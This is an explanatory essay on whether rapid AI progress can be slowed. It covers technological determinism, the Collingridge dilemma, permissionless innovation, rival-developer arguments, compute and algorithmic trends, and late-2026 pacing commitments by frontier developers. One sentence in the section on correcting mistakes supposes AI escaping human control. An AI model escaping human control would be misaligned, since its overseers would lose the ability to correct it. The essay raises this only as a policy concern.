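# Innovation and Caution in AI Development: Is Rapid Progress Inevitable, and Who Sets the Norms?

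## What does it mean to call AI progress inevitable?

Artificial intelligence (AI) models have quickly become more capable in recent years, and people disagree about how much anyone can change the pace. Some think the gains will come whatever companies, governments or voters decide. Others think the pace depends on decisions about money, staff, chips and rules. People in this debate often mean different things by "inevitable".

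### How companies build and release a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that builds such models. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers start building one with pretraining, in which they run an enormous amount of text and other data through the model while a training program repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. The model gains its basic abilities at this stage. Pretraining is also the most expensive and time-consuming stage, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Much of the expense is compute, the computing work needed to train, test or run a model, measured in arithmetic operations. More compute usually makes models more capable. So does algorithmic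 progress, meaning improvements in method that give the same capability with less compute.

Further training follows, much of it reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, test what the model can do, look for dangerous abilities such as breaking into computer systems, and check its alignment, which is how well its behaviour matches what people want.

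The developer then deploys the model, or puts it to use. Deployment can be internal, where the developer's own staff use the model for tasks such as writing code or running experiments, or external, where customers use it. Some developers also publish the model's parameters, so that anyone can download and run it. This makes it an open-weight model, which the developer cannot recall.

Internal deployment has become important because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable models, which then help build the next ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers attributed much of the speedup to help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over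 safety concerns*.

A developer can wait at any of these stages. OpenAI paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for a little more than two weeks in 2026 and then gave it to a limited set of users, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, according to a post by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. A very capable model can therefore exist for months before the public sees it, so its arrival date depends on which stage is counted.

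At the end of 2026, the main American frontier developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that these American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Those short gaps are a major reason people doubt that anyone can slow down without falling behind.

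### Four claims behind one word

Someone who calls AI progress inevitable may be making one or more of four claims. The arrival claim is that somebody will eventually build very capable AI. The pace claim, which is stronger, is that this will happen at about the present speed. The form claim is that AI will also look much as it does now, with a handful of companies training huge general-purpose models and selling access to them. The futility claim, usually presented as a conclusion from the others, is that no one gains by holding back.

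The history of penicillin shows how a technology could be bound to arrive without its date or form being fixed. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, notes that Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to develop it as a drug until 1939. Around 1930, bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. If somebody was bound to develop such a drug eventually, the arrival claim is true of it, but the date still wasn't fixed, since eleven years passed for lack of effort. The form doesn't seem to have been fixed either. People had noticed over thousands of years that moulds, other fungi and plants held bacteria back, so a drug might have started from something other than Fleming's mould.

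The eleven-year delay in developing penicillin was a disaster for people who fell ill in the 1930s. If the mould had been dangerous instead, the same delay would have been a benefit. So the claim that a technology will eventually arrive does not by itself show that slowing it is futile. But penicillin is not evidence that people can slow a technology on purpose, because nobody was trying to delay it.

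Grace suspects that people go from believing AI will eventually arrive to believing it is futile to slow it down because they habitually treat any nonzero force as unlimited: "if stalling AI can't be forever, then it's essentially zero time". She concedes that this may be unfair. A better argument for futility, which she reports from the blogger Scott Alexander, is that if careful developers slow down, reckless ones will get there first. This argument doesn't depend on confusing "eventually" with "now", but it does assume that some developers hold back while others carry on. It has much less force against a slowdown that covers all developers, and whether anyone could arrange one depends on politics and verification.

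The claims also differ in how they can be tested. The arrival claim has no deadline, so no number of slow years would refute it. The pace claim can be tested with ordinary evidence about what speeds progress up and what holds it back.

### Hard and soft determinism

Historians argued about inevitability long before AI, under the name of technological determinism. In the sense most relevant here, this is the view that technology develops along a path that human choices do little to alter. Determinists commonly add that technology shapes society. Karl Marx famously wrote that "the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill gives you the industrial capitalist. Smith's essay collection *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994) treats that remark as the start of the modern debate.

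The collection's introduction distinguishes hard determinism from soft determinism. Conley, in *Technological Determinism (MSTU 4020; Week 2)*, explains that hard determinists attribute the power to bring about change to technology itself, while soft determinists place technology among social, economic, political and cultural conditions. EBSCO's *Technological determinism* distinguishes the two by whether people have any control. In its account, the hard view treats technology as an independent force that nobody can control, while the soft view holds that people still influence what it does.

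A hard determinist about AI has reason to accept the claims about arrival, pace and form together, while a soft determinist can accept the arrival claim without the other two. Better chips and published methods may push the world towards very capable AI, but investors, courts and voters may still affect when it comes and who controls it. Much of the talk of AI's inevitability sounds like hard determinism, but the arguments behind it are often soft determinist ones about money and rivalry, which people have sometimes managed to redirect.

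The historian Thomas Hughes thought that social choices best explain how a young technical system behaves, while determinism best explains a mature one, which has built up an inertia he called "technological momentum". The Frailest Thing's review *Does Technology Drive History?* presents this as a middle way between determinism and its critics. If Hughes was right, the pace of AI may be easier to change now than after another decade of data centres, contracts and habits.

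### When to step in

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the same difficulty from the point of view of someone who has to act, and called it the dilemma of control in *The social control of technology* (1980). People can change a technology while it is young, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow", as quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018). In his example, changing the design or use of the car would have been easy in 1908, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution. Amodei's reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) illustrates the early half of the dilemma. He explained that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense to him because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them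 about the dangers of later ones.

Many readers take the dilemma as advice to regulate early. The American policy analyst Adam Thierer, quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Collingridge dilemma*, objects to what he sees as its implicit call to control new technologies pre-emptively, while they are young and manageable. Collingridge himself, who put little faith in better prediction, recommended different remedies. Genus and Stirling report that these included keeping several technical options open, so that society does not depend on any one of them, and making decisions that people can later correct. A system of many small units is easier to change than one with a few very large, specialised and expensive units. Frontier AI, with its few developers and vast data centres, looks more like the kind of system he warned about.

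The precautionary principle is one approach to acting under uncertainty. In a much-cited passage of the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This rule is fairly modest because it removes uncertainty as an excuse for delay but does not require anyone to prove that a product is harmless.

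In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2014) describes a much stricter version of the precautionary principle, the belief that society should curtail or forbid innovations until their developers can prove that they will cause no harm. He contrasts it with permissionless innovation, under which people may experiment with new technologies and business models by default. Anyone who wants to stop them must make a compelling case that serious harm will follow, and society deals with other problems if and when they appear.

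Thierer's main argument is that restrictions can prevent benefits that nobody sees. US rules kept commerce off the early Internet until 1989, and a 1982 MIT handbook told students that sending e-mail for profit over the Internet's forerunner was "both anti-social and illegal". Thierer writes that the people who made those rules meant well and probably could not imagine what they were preventing. He adds that societies learn by trial and error, and that people have more often than not adapted to new technologies through new habits and norms.

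The strict version of precaution is easier to criticize than the Rio wording, and Thierer has since softened his position. In Technology Liberation Front's *Does permissionless innovation even mean anything* (2017), he concedes that the principle comes in many versions and is not always as rigid as its critics suggest. He still objects that it does not specify when to take precautions or how to weigh their drawbacks. He also admits that both sides lack an agreed definition of technological harm. In Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir argue that some policymakers are less generous and present precaution about AI as little better than luddism.

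The two camps disagree most deeply about whether mistakes can be corrected afterwards. Trial and error works well where errors are small and reversible, as they are with most websites. Collingridge doubted that late correction would be easy, and people who fear that AI could escape human control doubt that it would be possible at all. Thierer's own exception for serious harm could apply to their concern, if they can make their case.

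The idea of permissionless innovation often appears alongside the belief that technological progress is inevitable, but the two are distinct. Dotson (2015) connects talk of permissionless innovation with the belief that certain technologies are unavoidable, and Thierer quotes a colleague, Eli Dourado, as saying that new technologies "may be coming whether we want them or not". But throughout the book, Thierer warns that regulators could smother innovation, which implies that policy affects its pace.

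### Norms, commitments and laws

Developers can hold back without a law requiring it. A norm is a shared expectation about how developers should behave, whether or not a law backs it. Norms can be strong. Grace points out that hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in public, even among people who think they look better than modern ones, because it is not done. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law required the developer to make. A law applies to everyone in its scope, including those who never agreed to it, and a state can enforce it.

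A practice can begin as a voluntary promise and later become a norm or a law. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. OpenAI soon said it would do the same. These promises might become a norm if other companies came to feel odd without evaluators of their own. In November Amodei asked for a law. Frontier safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers say which capabilities call for which safeguards, also began as voluntary commitments.

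The White House accord of 29 September 2026 falls somewhere between a voluntary norm and a law. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes its four layers: controls inside the company, an internal team to check that they work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the rest. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". No court can enforce it, although its text leaves open the possibility that the measures will become law. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, which broke no rule. Thierer would prefer to leave many such matters to voluntary norms, since he thinks that turning every sensible norm into a law reduces the freedom to innovate. Amodei argues, according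 to UA.News, that only a law can secure widespread compliance.

### The dispute in late 2026

By December 2026 few of the leading participants were defending inevitability in all four senses. In September Amodei had called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in frontier capability, without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up. The heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft broadly agreed. Trump did not. Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* records him saying that the United States must not surrender its lead over China, a national version of the futility claim. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, saw pacing as an attempt to curb China's AI development. The investor Michael Burry suspected that established companies wanted to hold off competitors, while David Sacks, formerly Trump's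 AI adviser, told Anthropic and OpenAI that the easiest way not to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, was to agree not to build it. On 30 November Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, though he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* judged even the best safety standard that Anthropic holds up to its rivals "woefully inadequate". OpenAI's leaders went further than Amodei on one point in *People must remain in control of the future*, published within hours of his essay. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, which implies that even building it is a choice, at least at OpenAI.

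## What are the arguments that rapid capability gains cannot be stopped?

### Simultaneous invention

The oldest argument for inevitability starts from the observation that different people often make the same discovery independently at about the same time. In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 examples. They credited four astronomers with discovering sunspots in 1611, and both Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz with inventing calculus. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both designed a telephone in 1876, and their lawyers went to the patent office on the same day.

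Different people often make the same invention independently. This would seldom happen if inventions depended on rare individuals, so they must depend mainly on what a society already knows. Once that knowledge is in place, somebody will take the next step. The American technology writer Kevin Kelly applies this reasoning to Charles Darwin in *Progression of the Inevitable*. Had Darwin died on his famous voyage, Kelly writes, people would now celebrate Alfred Wallace, who worked out natural selection independently after reading the same book by Thomas Malthus. Likewise, if chips, data and published methods have put very capable AI within reach, the loss of any one company would not prevent it.

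Ogburn and Thomas thought that inventions were inevitable if the preconditions were in place, but could not be predicted, according to AcaWiki's summary of their article, *Are Inventions Inevitable?* The sociologist Merton (1963) held that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once enough knowledge has accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem. AI now meets both conditions, but the number of investigators depends on salaries, investment and law, so companies and governments can change it.

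A list of famous coincidences also can't show how common they are. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gives better figures. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to their current project, which implies a risk of about 2.5% over a whole project. Biologists working out the shapes of proteins log their results before publication, and between 1999 and 2017 about 2.9% of those proteins had more than one independent discoverer. The share was only about 0.02% for American patents.

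Clancy uses these rates to estimate what would happen if a researcher dropped an idea. If the chance that someone else publishes it is *p* each year, the chance that nobody does so in 20 years is (1 − *p*)²⁰. That chance is 54–67% if *p* is 2–3%, but only 12% if *p* is 10%. Clancy suggests that the higher rate may be more accurate for ideas that are recognizably important, because many more people pursue them. The most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

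Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, looked for duplicates among breakthroughs in particular. They used a score called the disruption index:

D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

Here i is the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references, j is the number that cite both, and k is the number that cite only the references. A high score suggests that the paper has replaced the older work it built on. Li and colleagues took 12,564 influential, high-scoring papers published between 1900 and 2020 and grouped those that shared a most-cited reference. They treated each group as a multiple discovery, and a few groups were far larger than chance alone would produce. Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions, though funding, infrastructure and collaboration shape "how and when" they happen.

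Their test is loose, since two papers can replace the same predecessor without reporting the same discovery or being independent. One of their examples is the double helix of DNA, which James Watson and Francis Crick described in 1953, as did Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling. But Watson and Crick had drawn on Franklin's data.

Simultaneous invention supports the arrival claim for AI well, since many people are working on it, but it supports the pace claim less. Ogburn and Thomas's own list includes Gregor Mendel's work on heredity, which he presented in 1865 and three botanists rediscovered in 1900. Ogburn and Thomas thought such long gaps had special explanations. AI also has far more people working on it than heredity had then, but the present pace depends on those people continuing.

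The claim that a technology's form is inevitable has less support. Clancy describes how the First World War divided scientists into two camps that could barely read each other's journals. Their research topics drifted further apart each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis spent 20 years stuck on a problem of a kind that Soviet mathematicians had studied extensively. Clancy concludes that the main trunk of knowledge is robust but the positions of "the branches and twigs are not". Very capable AI might be part of the trunk, while training huge general-purpose models in a few companies' data centres might be a branch.

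### The technological completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made a broader claim about the very long run. His conjecture, as stated in EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, is that humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, "provided that scientific and technological development efforts do not cease". Human brains are physical objects, so the laws of physics evidently allow general intelligence. If they also allow people to build it, and research continues, the conjecture implies that people eventually will.

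The conjecture is about what people will be able to do, and leaves open which devices will make it possible. It therefore supports the arrival claim but not the form claim. It also gives no date. Bostrom (2009) himself observes that early in our species' history, tens of thousands of years would pass without much technological accumulation.

The conjecture assumes that research continues, so it makes no prediction about a world where all research stops. It does imply that if the world keeps doing science but forbids one branch of it, such as frontier AI, the ban will eventually fail. One reason to believe this is that small chances add up. If there is a 5% chance each decade that somebody develops the technology despite the ban, the chance that this happens is about 40% within a century and 92% within five centuries. But there is also about a 60% chance that the ban holds for a full century,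 so it would not be futile. The chance per decade could also change, since governments might get better or worse at enforcing the ban.

Bostrom still thinks people should try to influence technology. He has long argued for differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. Even if every important capability eventually arrives, a vaccine is far more useful if it comes before an engineered virus than after it.

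### Competition between societies

Neither of these arguments explains why a society that dislikes a technology would adopt it anyway. The political scientist Allan Dafoe offered an explanation, which he called military–economic adaptationism, in a 2015 article on technological determinism. Societies compete for wealth and military power, and some technologies, together with the institutions needed to use them, make a society richer or stronger. A society that refuses them tends to lose wars, trade and influence until it copies its rivals or falls under their control. Over time, as in natural selection, most of the world ends up with the powerful technologies without anyone having to plan it, even if many people would have preferred otherwise.

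Dafoe thought this happens only under certain conditions, the most prominent of which is the scale of analysis. Competition can cancel out the effects of local decisions over centuries and across many societies, but those decisions can matter a great deal within one country or one decade. Historians who study a single invention closely tend to find people making choices. The mechanism also requires rivals who can reach each other. Japan's rulers restricted firearms for some 250 years while the country was largely isolated, but Japan rearmed and industrialised within a few decades after American warships arrived in 1853.

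Disputes about AI mostly concern the next few years, a handful of companies and two leading countries, which is a small scale for an argument about long-run selection. With so few competitors, a single agreement could cover most of them. But AI might shorten the time selection needs. If a lead in AI quickly produced better weapons, faster research and still better AI, a country that held back could fall seriously behind in years rather than generations.

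Competition can also reward companies for taking risks. Grace argues that if some kinds of AI would do their own creators far more harm than good, there is no deep economic incentive to build them, although people might still do so by mistake. This argument works best when the danger is obvious in advance and falls on the builder, and is weaker when the harm comes after the gains or falls on everyone. For example, a company can win customers this year by skipping safety tests, while its careful rivals would also suffer in any disaster that followed.

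Dafoe's mechanism supports the arrival claim and gives some support to the form claim, since competition favours whatever kind of AI brings the most power. It supports the pace claim only where rivalry is intense. It is the best available argument that it would be futile for a single country to give up advanced AI for good. It is a weaker argument against an agreement among the main rivals, because such an agreement would reduce the competition that drives the mechanism.

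### Mechanize's case for a fixed future

The boldest recent version of the argument that rapid capability gains cannot be stopped comes from the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate work. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way.

The first argument is that people can't freely choose the order in which they invent technologies, because each technology depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on ground lenses. Proponents cite simultaneous inventions and the similarities between societies that had no contact. For example, when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found a civilisation with irrigation, street grids, currency and a professional army.

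Their next premise is that efforts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages. Nuclear power was easy to restrict, they argue, because coal, oil and gas do a similar job for a similar price. Nuclear weapons had no such substitute, and many countries built them.

Finally, they argue that AI that can fully replace workers has this kind of advantage over AI that only assists them. A cleaner using a vacuum cleaner must still be in the room, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms without any cleaners. Barnett and colleagues conclude that full automation will come, and that the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to start it.

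If sound, this reasoning would establish the arrival claim and a strong version of the form claim, since it predicts that AI will replace workers rather than assist them. It does not establish the pace claim. Barnett and colleagues concede that barriers can cause delay. They also urge readers to accelerate automation because of the medical cures and wealth it could bring. That advice makes sense only if human choices affect the speed.

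Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough compute to train a model at the level of GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. This fits the idea that inventions quickly follow their prerequisites, but it is one case, and the lag for penicillin was eleven years. They also include the wheel among the inventions that distant civilisations made independently, but Ogburn thought people had very probably invented it only once. Craftsmen in ancient Mexico did put wheels on small clay figures, but nobody there seems to have used carts, probably because they had no animals to pull them.

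The premise about irresistible advantages is hard to test. Barnett and colleagues accept that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but reply that its benefits would take decades or centuries to appear and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. That's a fair point about cloning, but the same reply could be used for any technology that people have held back: its advantage was too slow, or not enough time has passed. Even nuclear weapons fit the premise imperfectly, since most countries that started or considered a weapons programme later abandoned it.

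Their encryption example is closer to AI. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, and the effort collapsed within five years as the software spread over the Internet. Open-weight models spread in the same way. But training a new frontier model requires vast numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which are much harder to copy or hide than a program.

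Some critics accept more of the argument than others. Keller, who leans towards determinism, writes in *Water Above the Ocean* that how a society produces things substantially predicts its nature. But Keller objects that Barnett and colleagues give almost no evidence for their other claim, that a highly automated world will be very good by default. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects that they treat humanity's ability to coordinate as fixed. People coordinate poorly now, Kulveit argues, but a civilisation that acted more deliberately could choose its path through the possible technologies. This defeats the claim that choosing a path is impossible in principle, though it doesn't show that the world will learn to coordinate in time.

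In a rebuttal, the Cosmos Institute proposes building an AI equivalent of renewable energy: transformative AI that keeps people involved. By Mechanize's own reasoning, if good substitutes made nuclear power easier to refuse, AI tools that worked nearly as well as full automation would make full automation easier to refuse too. But nobody yet knows whether such tools could stay competitive as models improve.

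The founders' description of economic incentives as "unavoidable" is also open to Grace's objection that people treat finite pressures as unlimited. Her example is dismissing a regulation as worthless because it would not obstruct every dangerous project. A tax, a liability rule or a shortage of willing engineers can reduce an incentive without eliminating it, and investors respond to such differences.

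Mechanize has a business interest in engineers and investors believing that automation will happen with or without them, and the essay ends with a job advertisement inviting readers to help "accelerate the inevitable". That is a reason to check the steps of the argument closely, though it doesn't make the reasoning wrong.

### "If we do not build it, someone else will"

The most practical argument is that if one developer withdraws, a rival will soon build the same thing anyway. Withdrawing would then change only who builds it, and might make matters worse if the rival is less careful. This argument supports the claim that stopping is futile without relying on a theory of history, but it holds only if a rival would in fact build the same thing soon.

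Suppose developer A would finish a model with some dangerous capability in January, and developer B would finish a similar one in July. If A withdraws, the capability arrives six months later. If B then progresses as fast as A would have, every later milestone also comes six months late. Six months can make a large difference in a fast-moving field. If the length of task that the best model can complete doubled every four months, six months would be one and a half doublings, or a factor of about 2.8. On any given date, the best model could then complete tasks only about a third as long as if A had stayed.

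B's plans may also change when A leaves. The possibilities below are invented, but they show how much depends on B's response.

| After A withdraws | The capability arrives in | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| B keeps to its plan | July | 6 months |
| B hires A's staff, wins A's customers and saves two months | May | 4 months |
| B had been learning from A's methods and loses three months | October | 9 months |
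| B withdraws too, and developer C is a year behind A | The following January | 12 months |

Many developers care less about when a more capable model arrives than about who builds it first. Suppose that A's model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and B's has a 3% chance. A might reason that it should stay in the race because a 2% risk is better than a 3% risk. But this assumes that A's success would stop B from building its own model or make B's model safe. If B goes ahead in July regardless, the world runs both risks. If the two risks are independent, the total is 1 − (0.98 × 0.97), or about 4.9%, compared with 3% if A withdraws.

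A could still be right to stay if it made B much safer, for instance by sharing safety methods or persuading a government to set standards. In this example, A would have to cut B's risk from 3% to about 1% for staying to be no worse than leaving. A careful developer that keeps building is therefore relying on its influence over rivals at least as much as on its own caution. Staying would also make sense if A believed that B's model was far more dangerous and that A could prevent its release.

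Each company can truthfully argue that another is close behind, but all of them together could delay progress for much longer than any one could alone. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so if one of them stopped, the delay would usually be only a few months. If all of them stopped, the delay might be six to twelve months, because Chinese developers would then be the nearest rivals. An agreement that also covered the Chinese companies would lengthen the delay, because the remaining developers are further behind.

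Grace also objects to the word "we" in such arguments. People in the United States often ask what "we" should do and decide that Americans cannot slow down because China would carry on. But if fear of China were the only thing stopping the United States from slowing down, China would be very well placed to propose that both countries do so, and the Americans would have reason to accept. Whether either side would keep its word depends on how much it could gain by cheating and how soon the other would find out.

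## What determines how fast AI capabilities improve?

What drives AI progress determines how much a withdrawal or an agreement would delay it. Developers improve models by using more compute, finding better methods and spending more on skilled staff, and they increasingly use AI to do part of the research. Different people control each input, and some inputs are much easier to change than others.

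To compare them, researchers need a measure of capability that works for old and new models alike, and any single test soon becomes too easy. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by putting models and tests on one scale. They assumed that a model of capability C, taking a test of difficulty D, gets an expected score of

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

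where a is how sharply scores on that test rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty gets half marks. Many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, so a computer can estimate all the capabilities and difficulties together. The research group Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic keeps its own version, which includes models it has not released.

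### Compute

Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The world's total AI computing capacity has also grown nearly fivefold a year, rising by a factor of 1,000 between the start of 2022 and the spring of 2026, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*. Capacity grew this fast partly because a huge chip industry already existed. Its factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to AI chips fairly easily. Some of these advantages will eventually run out.

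A few companies control the supply of computing power for AI. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and a handful of cloud companies own most of the large data centres. Governments can restrict sales, as the United States does with exports to China. A developer can move chips from training to serving customers within a day, but new factories and power connections take years. People can therefore slow the growth of compute much faster than they can speed it up.

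### Algorithmic progress

Ho and colleagues also used their scale to estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train this year would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ next year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ the year after. The figure is uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study that Ho also led, found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is only a 2.8-fold drop each year.

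The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, gives a rough check. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on the same hardware. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speedup, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. That is nearly sixfold a year over about two years. But methods that speed up training for one small model don't always work on a large one.

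In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued that better methods matter even more than these figures suggest. His essay, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the essay by 机器之心, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capability in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, took about 2 × 10²⁵. So these Claude models used less than five times as much compute as a model four years older. The general trend of fivefold growth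 a year would have produced that increase in one year.

Kaplan thinks a developer could conceivably stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in any training run. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers also need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals. If he is right, other companies may depend more on very large runs.

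Many of the gains came after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining losses, but their scores on Anthropic's index rose from 130 to 140.5. OpenAI's o3 predicted raw text hardly any better than GPT-4o but scored 149 to GPT-4o's 127. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so better methods don't explain all of these gains. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from OpenAI's figures that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely after pretraining.

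In 2026 pretraining began improving quickly again at both companies. 机器之心 cites a METR analysis that found OpenAI's loss had been falling roughly four to ten times faster since early 2026, but its capability scores had not accelerated as much. Faster improvement on one measure can therefore exaggerate how much the overall pace has changed.

Researchers control algorithmic progress less tightly than chipmakers control chips. A company can keep a method secret for a while, but employees change jobs, researchers publish papers, and rivals learn from seeing what works. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans so closely. Nobody can withdraw a method once it has spread, but companies can slow the search for new ones by moving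 researchers or experimental compute to other work.

### What would happen if compute stopped growing?

Suppose that training compute grows 4-fold a year and efficiency grows 6-fold. Effective compute, meaning the compute that a developer with last year's methods would need to get the same result, then grows 24-fold. If capability rises by an equal step each time effective compute multiplies by a given factor, the pace of progress is proportional to the logarithm of that growth. Freezing training compute removes the 4 and leaves

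ln 6 / ln 24 = 1.79 / 3.18 ≈ 56%

of the former pace. Progress that used to take 12 months would take about 21. With Epoch AI's fivefold figure instead of 4, effective compute grows 30-fold a year and a freeze leaves 53%.

| Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Pace left after a freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 6-fold | 24-fold | 56% |
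| 5-fold | 6-fold | 30-fold | 53% |
| 5-fold | 2.8-fold | 14-fold | 39% |
| 2-fold | 6-fold | 12-fold | 72% |

The figure 2.8 is the older estimate of efficiency gains. The last row describes a hypothetical developer whose training runs only double each year. Anthropic may be closer to this case, in which limits on training compute have much less effect.

A single cut in training compute delays a developer less than people might expect. If effective compute is growing 30-fold a year, a developer that halves its training compute falls behind by ln 2 / ln 30 of a year, or about two and a half months. ChinaTalk likewise argues that American companies could give up a large share of their compute without losing much ground, because each step in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took.

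These are only first estimates, mainly because they treat compute and algorithms as separate. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, which take compute, and the benefits of some methods appear only in large models. If a freeze covered experiments as well as training runs, efficiency would probably grow less than sixfold and the pace would fall further. But a company that could not add chips would have a strong reason to put its money and best people into efficiency. Nobody has observed which effect is larger, since every estimate of algorithmic progress comes from years when compute was growing fast.

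### Money and skilled staff

Money pays for the other inputs, and AI companies' revenue has been growing faster each year. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. Much of the increase came from Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year while OpenAI grew three- to fourfold. Higher revenue pays for more compute, which helps companies make better models and attract more customers. Anthropic also raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to UA.News.

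Customers and investors control this input and can change their minds within months, but contracts take longer to undo. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses a critic's list that includes $500 billion of compute deals by Anthropic. Commitments of this size illustrate Hughes's technological momentum, because a company that has promised to pay for data centres needs revenue to cover the payments.

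Money alone doesn't produce a frontier model. According to Second Thoughts, only five companies have been able to spend the billions of dollars needed, and three of them have little to show for it. It attributes Meta's poor results to dysfunction and turnover among leaders.

Skilled staff are harder to measure than money because a few researchers may account for much of a company's progress. Training a new expert takes years, but a company can reassign its existing experts within weeks. UA.News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Staff also have some control over the pace of progress, because they can refuse certain kinds of work or leave.

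### How much does AI speed up AI research?

METR's review of Anthropic is the best evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR spent about 11 weeks on the review, interviewed staff, and found that Anthropic's scores on its capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough guess that the use of AI explained about 80% of the acceleration. If that is right, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

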